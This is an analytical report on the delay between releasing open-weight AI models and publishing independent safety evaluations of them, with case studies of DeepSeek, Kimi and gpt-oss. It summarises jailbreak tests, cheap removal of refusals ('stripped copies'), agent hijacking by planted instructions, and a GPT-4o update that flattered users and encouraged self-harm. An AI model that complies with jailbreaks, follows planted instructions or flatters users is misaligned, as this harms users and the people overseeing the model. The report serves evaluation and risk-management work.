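# The gap between open-weight release and independent safety evaluation

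## What open-weight release is and how the delays are measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Large models have billions of them, and the largest have trillions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

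Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, calls such models "open-weight" and not "open source". The main alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the servers of its developer or another provider and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the moment the weights become downloadable as the important dividing line. Before then, the developer can update filters, cut off a user, watch for abuse or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

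Open release lets researchers study a model's internals, hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people without the money to train a large model adapt one to a neglected language. It also lets outsiders run safety tests that a hosted service does not permit.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and stripped copies

After the main training run, developers usually train a model further so that it refuses harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. This safety training changes the weights, so the download includes its effects. A hosted service usually has other protections around the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers. A developer can publish a filter with the weights,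 but users can choose not to run it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model's weights. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of prompt attacks at about 50% when the attacker had ten tries. The provider of a hosted model can respond by improving its filter or closing the attacker's account.

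A stripped copy is a modified version of an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training, but the result does not count as a stripped copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even a model built to withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining may resist for only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, points out that one skilled team can strip a model and post the result for ordinary users to download and run. This report therefore treats the first public stripped copy as a milestone, because until it appears, a person who wants the model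 without its refusals needs either a working jailbreak or some technical skill.

### Why nobody can recall or repair a downloaded model

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and it soon spread widely online.

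Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released that August, has had more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI has no comparable way to recall it. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delist a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Motivated misusers can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

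A safety finding published after a model's weights can still do some good. A company may switch models, a platform may delist the file, or the developer may train the next version differently. But none of this changes copies that people have already downloaded, and the people most likely to ignore the warning are those who want to exploit the flaw. It therefore matters whether the finding is published before or after people download the weights.

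### The intervals and two conditions

Four intervals, all in days, describe the order of events.

| Interval | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (H) | First access for hosted users or partners | Weights date: the day the weights become publicly downloadable |
| Stripping delay (S) | Weights date | First public stripped copy |
| Evaluation delay (E) | Evaluator's first possible access | Publication of the evaluator's results |
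| Delay to first documented misuse | Weights date | Earliest misuse on record |

An independent evaluation here means a safety test that a body other than the developer runs and publishes. Let the hosted service open on day 0, and let evaluators have access from that day. The weights then appear on day H, the first stripped copy on day H + S, and the results on day E. Two conditions follow:

- the results precede the weights if E < H;
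- the results precede the first stripped copy if E < H + S.

Evaluation results are more useful if they arrive before the weights are released (E < H), because the developer can still postpone the release or retrain the model. Results that arrive after release but before the first copy with its safeguards removed can only be used to warn people, though the warning still comes before the easiest route to misuse is available.

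In a hypothetical case, a developer opens a hosted service on 1 March and publishes the weights on 15 March, so H is 14. Someone posts a stripped copy on 18 March, so S is 3. An evaluation published on 11 March (E = 10) comes out before the weights. One published on 17 March (E = 16) comes out after the weights but a day before the stripped copy, and one published on 31 March (E = 30) comes out 13 days after the stripped copy. If the developer had published the weights on 1 March, without the hold, the same stripping delay would have put the stripped copy out on 4 March, a week before even the ten-day evaluation.

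When S is only a few days, the two conditions are nearly the same, and almost all of an evaluator's time has to come from the hold. If S is 3 days, an evaluation that takes 30 days requires a hold of more than 27 days to finish before the stripped copy appears, and more than 30 to finish before the weights are released. Each day of access before the hosted launch shortens the required hold by one day.

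### Problems of measurement

The weights date is easy to get wrong because news reports usually give the launch date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the two dates for five models. They were the same for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The weights came 11 days after the launch for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 264 days after for the largest version of GPT-2, in 2019. Counting from the launch adds the whole hold to the stripping delay, so in the invented case S would be 17 days instead of 3. Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: announcement, hosted access, weights, and the date on which a given kind of user can run it. That last date can be much later than the others. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so most people who could download the file can't run the full model.

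Evaluation delay (E) ends when the evaluation is published. It includes waiting, testing, writing and any official clearance, so it is a poor guide to how long a test takes. The evaluator may have started late or finished long before publication. E can also be misleading about what the developer knew, since an evaluator may share results privately weeks before publishing them. Publication is the date that matters for everyone else who has to decide whether to use the model.

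Labels do not reliably identify stripped copies, because a file advertised as having its refusals removed may still refuse or answer with nonsense. The largest recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found thousands of stripped copies and dated each by the day its Hugging Face page went up. An automated classifier sorted the candidates in a single pass. No human checked a sample, and 10a Labs did not measure how many stripped copies the classifier missed or how many files it wrongly included. The survey covered only Hugging Face, leaving out Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. A mislabelled file makes the stripping delay look too short, while a copy made in private, posted elsewhere or deleted before the count makes it look too long. A page's date also does not show whether anyone used the file.

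The record of misuse is the weakest of all. A hosted provider can search its logs for abuse, but a developer has no logs for a model that runs on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues list this among the main risks of open release, because the developer can neither detect a pattern of abuse nor trace an incident to its source. Misuse had begun by the date of the first documented case, but it may have begun earlier. A lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because few people are in a position to see misuse.

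Casper and colleagues describe an ecosystem of thousands of models, with no practical way to evaluate them all. Evaluators naturally choose well-known models, which also attract people who want to remove models' safeguards. Both delays are therefore probably shorter for a famous model than for an obscure one, and for many obscure models the evaluation delay has no end date because no evaluation takes place. Commey says the five cases illustrate differences in timing but cannot give frequencies for models in general. The same caution applies to any set of well-known releases.

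### Three kinds of outside test

A publication date is also hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluator tested. A capability test measures how well a model performs a potentially harmful task, such as finding a flaw in software. A jailbreak test measures how often prompts get past the model's refusals. A removal test measures what the model can do after the tester removes its safeguards.

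A hosted model needs at least the first two. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why one result cannot stand in for the other. A model may look safe only because it is not yet capable, which leaves its safeguards unproven, or only because its safeguards are working, which leaves the damage it could do without them unknown. An open-weight model's safeguards can be expected to fail. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from the weights. They treat ordinary tests, which look only at prompts and answers, as giving only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour.

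FAR.AI researchers have measured how much a test can miss when a model's safeguards are in place. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. To measure knowledge, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that were harmless in themselves but related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and they scored each model's most likely answer even where it would have refused. They measured willingness separately, as the share of openly dangerous requests the model complied with. The product of the two figures is what they call effective dangerous capability.

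The Llama 3 models' accuracy on biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance with dangerous requests, from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The safety training had taught the models to refuse such requests without removing their knowledge. For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would increase the product of accuracy and compliance from about 0.04 to about 0.81.

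The effect of size is the more important result. With safeguards in place, the product stayed low and roughly level from the smallest Llama to the largest, except for one 70-billion-parameter version that complied more readily. With safeguards removed, it rose with size, and Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern. Testing only the models as released would have shown almost no increase in danger across a 400-fold increase in size.

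These models are now old, and the measure is rough. Dombrowski and colleagues call it a proxy. A model that can answer a harmless question about a virus may be much less useful to someone trying to grow one, in which case the product overstates the danger. One of their two methods of removing safeguards also made the models worse at harmless trivia, by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases. They tested only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. In a companion summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), they add that their small test sets may not reveal everything a model can do. The exact figures should not be applied to 2026 models. However, the reason for the gap, that knowledge remains after the refusals are removed, applies to any model whose safety training works the same way.

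Developers seldom report removal tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025 and found such a test for only one, gpt-oss. Developers of the other families may have run tests without reporting them.

The two conditions change for outside evaluators. They can start capability and jailbreak tests the day a hosted service opens, but they normally need the weights for a removal test. Unless the developer shares the weights early, they can't start that test until the weights date, so the hold gives them no extra time and their results precede the first stripped copy only if E < S. In the invented case, they would have to finish in under three days, whether the developer held the weights back for two weeks or a year.

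## DeepSeek models: outside evaluations from January 2025 to May 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its performance was close to that of OpenAI's hosted model o1. DeepSeek did not hold back the weights, so outsiders without early access could not publish results before the weights were out.

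### The first eleven days

Security companies were quick to test R1. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) came out on 27 January, a week after the weights. Researchers at KELA, which tracks cybercrime, got R1 to help with ransomware and give instructions for making explosives and toxins. Meyer (2025) reports in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* that one of the successful jailbreaks was an old one OpenAI had already blocked in its recent models. Palo Alto Networks followed on 30 January and Enkrypt AI on 31 January, Axios reports in *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025).

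Fortune (2025) dates the best-known result to 31 January as well. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used an algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each. The algorithm found one for all 50, and the test cost less than $50.

An academic team was nearly as fast. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent 1,260 automatically written unsafe requests, spread evenly across 14 categories of harm, to a version of R1 and to OpenAI's hosted model o3-mini. OpenAI had admitted the team to its safety-testing programme, so they could start testing o3-mini on 21 January, before its public release. They started testing R1 on 28 January, after it was already available to download.

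| Published | Days after weights | Tester | Test of R1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7 | KELA | Known jailbreaks | Worked in a wide range of scenarios |
| 30 January | 10 | Palo Alto Networks | Basic jailbreaks | Phishing emails and malware |
| 31 January | 11 | Enkrypt AI | Mixed safety tests | Harmful content in 45% of tests |
| 31 January | 11 | Cisco | Automated jailbreak search, 50 requests | 100% success |
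| By 31 January | At most 11 | Arrieta and colleagues | 1,260 unsafe requests, 70-billion-parameter version | 12% unsafe answers |

In the same week, the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. DeepSeek secured the database before Wiz published its finding, but it could not fix copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

### What a quick jailbreak test can show

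R1 gave harmful answers 12%, 45% or 100% of the time, depending on the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why such figures need not conflict. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kinds of request, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test estimates its probability accurately.

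The number of attempts alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Arrieta and colleagues scored the answer to each request as written, while Cisco counted a success whenever its algorithm found any jailbreak that worked for a request. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.12 and 20 tries, this is about 0.92. Real tries are not independent, because a model refuses some requests much more firmly than others, but the same model could plausibly produce a low rate under the first method and a very high one under the second.

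The tested systems also differed. Arrieta and colleagues lacked the hardware to run the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so they used a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it. Their o3-mini result (1.2% unsafe answers) included the filter on OpenAI's service, which blocked 565 requests before they reached the model. The comparison is reasonable for someone choosing between a download and a hosted service, but it does not show how much of the difference came from the models themselves. The team also manually checked only the answers that an automated grader had marked as unsafe or unclear, so both rates may be too low.

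Cisco's sample of 50 requests was large enough to distinguish DeepSeek's model from OpenAI's o1-preview, but not from Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also open-weight. A model that complied with 94% of such requests would still comply with all 50 about one time in twenty. Futurism noted that Llama 3.1 had failed 96% of the time in the same test, or 48 times out of 50, and a gap of two requests could easily be chance. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives o1-preview's failure rate as 26%, too far below DeepSeek's 100% to be easily explained by chance.

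One success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, so 50 requests were ample evidence that R1's safeguards were weak. They didn't show whether R1's answers would have helped a criminal, what the most dangerous things R1 could do were, or why the safeguards were weak. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged the model's safety, and a reader replied that DeepSeek might have put little effort into safety. Cisco and Enkrypt also sell products that protect AI systems, and both recommended adding such protections to R1.

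Studies that took longer examined more. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025) tested R1 in Chinese against the risk categories of a Chinese government standard, which the English-language tests had not covered. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), published more than ten weeks after the release of R1's weights, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. That comparison bears on Cisco's suggestion because it raises the possibility that reasoning training itself weakened the safeguards. The paper also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on two other open-weight models.

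In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated its own model's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It gave a higher rating to the model combined with the company's "risk control system", which people who download the weights need not run. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further training by users could compromise the model's protections.

### What outsiders usually test

Outside evaluations in general focus mostly on harmful answers. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources published after release, 152 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (detailed evaluation) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who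 label and moderate data.

Developers averaged 0.72 and outside evaluators 2.62. Sensitive content was the most consistently covered subject. The researchers counted 66 outside evaluations of DeepSeek's models, of which 43 covered sensitive content, one covered privacy and none covered environmental impact. OpenAI's models had 518, and the researchers think popularity explains most such differences.

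The gap in scores probably overstates how much better outsiders are. A developer that reports nothing scores 0, while an outside study is included only if it contains an evaluation. Among outside studies, Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their search, which favours detailed work and leaves out most company blog posts like Cisco's. They excluded evaluations by government institutes and specialist groups from the figures because these mainly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study therefore can't show how often outsiders test for the most dangerous capabilities.

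### CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. NIST published the main results of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

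By 30 September 2025, R1's weights had been public for 253 days. R1-0528 had been out for 125 days, counting from 28 May, and V3.1 for 40 days, counting from 21 August.

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The 94% rate was close to what Cisco had found eight months earlier. Although R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, the update had not fixed this vulnerability.

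CAISI also tested agents, models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

A late warning is more useful against hijacking than against jailbreaks, because hijacking harms the person or company running the model, who therefore has a reason to add protections or switch to another model. But this warning came after many people had adopted DeepSeek's models, whose downloads from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

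The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The announcement was openly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it showed that "American AI dominates". Its political tone is a reason to read the framing with care, but does not by itself cast doubt on the measured rates.

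Most of the 253 days passed before CAISI was told to evaluate Chinese models. NIST says CAISI was created from the former US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and the government's AI Action Plan gave it this task in July. CAISI published its evaluation within about three months.

### Two faster reports

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later, on 12 December. CAISI ran eight benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found that the model improved modestly on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and both models scored 40% on the other.

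CAISI also tested censorship in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The published evaluation has no jailbreak or hijacking results. A month after release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point.

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, according to Digital Today, and CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May, so the delay was at most 30 days. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed as well as models released two months before it.

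The published evaluation contains no jailbreak, hijacking or censorship results. The eight-month figure has some bearing on safety, because it estimates how long a capability stays available only through hosted services before people can download it. But only one of the nine benchmarks, a set of hacking challenges, directly tested something an attacker might do. CAISI ran only some of those challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the full score from them.

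### The dispute over the eight-month lag

CAISI combined the nine results with a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and it assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance. CAISI estimated the lag by comparing V4 Pro with earlier American models on this scale.

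Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that three benchmarks account for the large gap.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
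| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight. For V4 Pro, the hacking challenges and the puzzles were each the only benchmark in their domain, and PortBench was one of two in its domain. These three therefore carry half the weight across the model's nine benchmarks. Brand and Lambert contrasted the result with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which applies the same kind of statistics to a different set of benchmarks. On that index, the gap has been three to seven months since R1.

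Brand and Lambert also argued that CAISI's tests underrate what models can do, because CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget, while developers train models to work inside more elaborate coding programs. As an example, they cited a real program of about a million lines that had already been moved to another programming language with AI help. This criticism applies to American models too, so it makes the size of the gap uncertain but doesn't show that CAISI's estimate is too high. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the hosted ones than Lambert does.

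CAISI's original report partly addresses this. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look weak, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. PortBench and CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. V4 Pro's lower scores on these two benchmarks could mean that its public scores overstate its ability, or that CAISI's setup was poorly suited to it. Running all the models on unseen tasks with the tools their developers recommend would help show which explanation is right.

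CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, does not mention the criticism. Its results table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, but the assessment still uses simple tools for most tasks and an estimated hacking score for V4 Pro. CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, which supports the critics' general point that the test setup affects scores.

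### Shorter delays and narrower reports

| Model | CAISI's delay in days | Performance benchmarks | Jailbreaks and hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 253 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 125 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 8 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At most 30 | 9 | No | No |

V3.1 is a better baseline than R1 for the official delay because it was the newest model in CAISI's first evaluation. From V3.1 onward, the delay fell from 40 days to 36 and then to 30 or less. Measured from R1, it fell by almost 90%, but most of that drop reflects CAISI's late start.

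The faster reports covered less, but it is unclear whether speed was the reason. CAISI completed the full set of tests on V3.1 in 40 days, only four more than it took for the narrower report on Kimi K2 Thinking. It was already running the tests on two other DeepSeek models, which must have helped. CAISI may have left out the censorship results as a matter of policy. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them and to ask about news reports of blocked assessments.

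CAISI eventually tested V4 Pro for jailbreaks and hijacking but published the results only as a comparison in the July assessment of GLM-5.2, at least 69 days after V4 Pro's release.

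## gpt-oss: testing by the developer before release, August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, needs one specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Before the release, OpenAI removed the larger model's safeguards, trained it further for dangerous work and measured the result. It published its findings on the same day as the weights.

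### Two postponements

On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release until later in the summer, writing that the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI's open model is delayed*). On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". His reason was that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that the model "can't be deprecated", or retired (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*).

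The release came 25 days after the July announcement, about three weeks later than planned. OpenAI's account of the testing includes no timeline, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the company did in those weeks. The worst-case tests had begun before the delay. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that they consulted two collections of hacking challenges on 16 May, eight weeks before Altman's second announcement. The postponement therefore extended a programme already under way, and three weeks might not have been enough for a developer starting from nothing.

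Unlike in a hold, the hosted version and the weights came out on the same day, so only OpenAI and the assessors it chose could use the extra time.

### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, ran a removal test that also included further training in dangerous skills. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's own training methods to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They did not test the smaller model this way.

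One version that OpenAI trained almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. OpenAI also trained a specialist biology version to search the web and a specialist cybersecurity version on 264 hacking challenges.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company wanted to answer before release:

- Could an attacker bring the model up to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
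- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

"High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI hosts and had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

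| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Lower | Clearly higher |

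No model matched the expert baseline on either test of faulty lab procedures (54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests before the release. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access.

Fine-tuning made little difference to gpt-oss's performance on cybersecurity tests. The specialist version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The original model had never refused a cyber test, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Most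 of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open-weight models' abilities in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model scored about as well.

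### How well the results support the release

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, it fine-tuned only gpt-oss to be more harmful. It tested the others without such training and used jailbreaks where they refused. An attacker could presumably have fine-tuned those models too, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead in harmful capabilities.

The evidence that gpt-oss stayed below High is weaker, because any failure to bring out the model's full ability makes the model look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that more elaborate tools might have raised the scores. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been High. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Greenblatt still thought releasing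 it made the world safer on balance.

A rule based on significant advances also depends on what other developers have just released. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI's own follow-up found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The same model would have counted as a larger advance if OpenAI had released it before those two. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

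Mowshowitz thought the two-part rule was the right one if a different answer would have stopped the release. OpenAI says only that the results "contributed to" its decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured itself against a changing standard under its own framework, with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation.

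The study also tested a safeguard that does not rely on refusals. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on the biology tests, but the result was discouraging, with the two models performing about equally well.

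### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data, and had an hour to question the OpenAI researchers. According to METR, the preliminary results in that draft came from o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments in light of the reviewers' advice.

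The reviewers assessed the methods and results but did not repeat the experiments. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the fine-tuning needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have. That is a fair reason for not asking METR to redo the training, but testing the resulting model takes far less computing power, so it is a poor reason for keeping outsiders from doing that. SecureBio did test a fine-tuned version, but OpenAI summarised the results in its own model card, so readers had only the developer's account of them.

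METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and improve either the tests or the attempt to bring out dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

| | Recommendations | Adopted | Urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
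| METR alone, by METR's table | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and 1 in part |

METR also notes that OpenAI credited itself with adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, one more than the total in METR's own table.

Some of the advice improved the tests. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added fine-tuning material on faulty lab procedures and a new test, TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures were not online for models to memorise. OpenAI rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying this would leave a major gap.

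METR cared about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A model's score on that test could therefore decide whether it counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders can't check the published scores against them.

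METR published its review on 23 October 2025, 79 days after OpenAI released the weights. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, and at OpenAI's request METR cut a passage comparing the published study with the earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November show the same requirement for written approval before publication.

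The public waited 79 days for a reviewer's own account, but OpenAI had the advice before the release and summarised it in the model card on the first day. METR's review was not an independent evaluation in the strict sense, because METR ran no safety tests on gpt-oss.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for doing the fine-tuning, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had rejected. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, then dropped the promise.

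### Jailbreaks, stripped copies and outside tests

In the first reported jailbreak, a well-known jailbreaker got past the models' safeguards within hours of release, according to an article dated 7 August (Gülen, 2025). The article gives the release date as 7 August, but the models came out on 5 August, so it is evidence only that the jailbreak happened within two days of release. OpenAI had invited outsiders to look for flaws through a $500,000 contest at launch.

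Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of stripped copies appeared after the release, but they do not date the first one, so their article does not show how soon it appeared.

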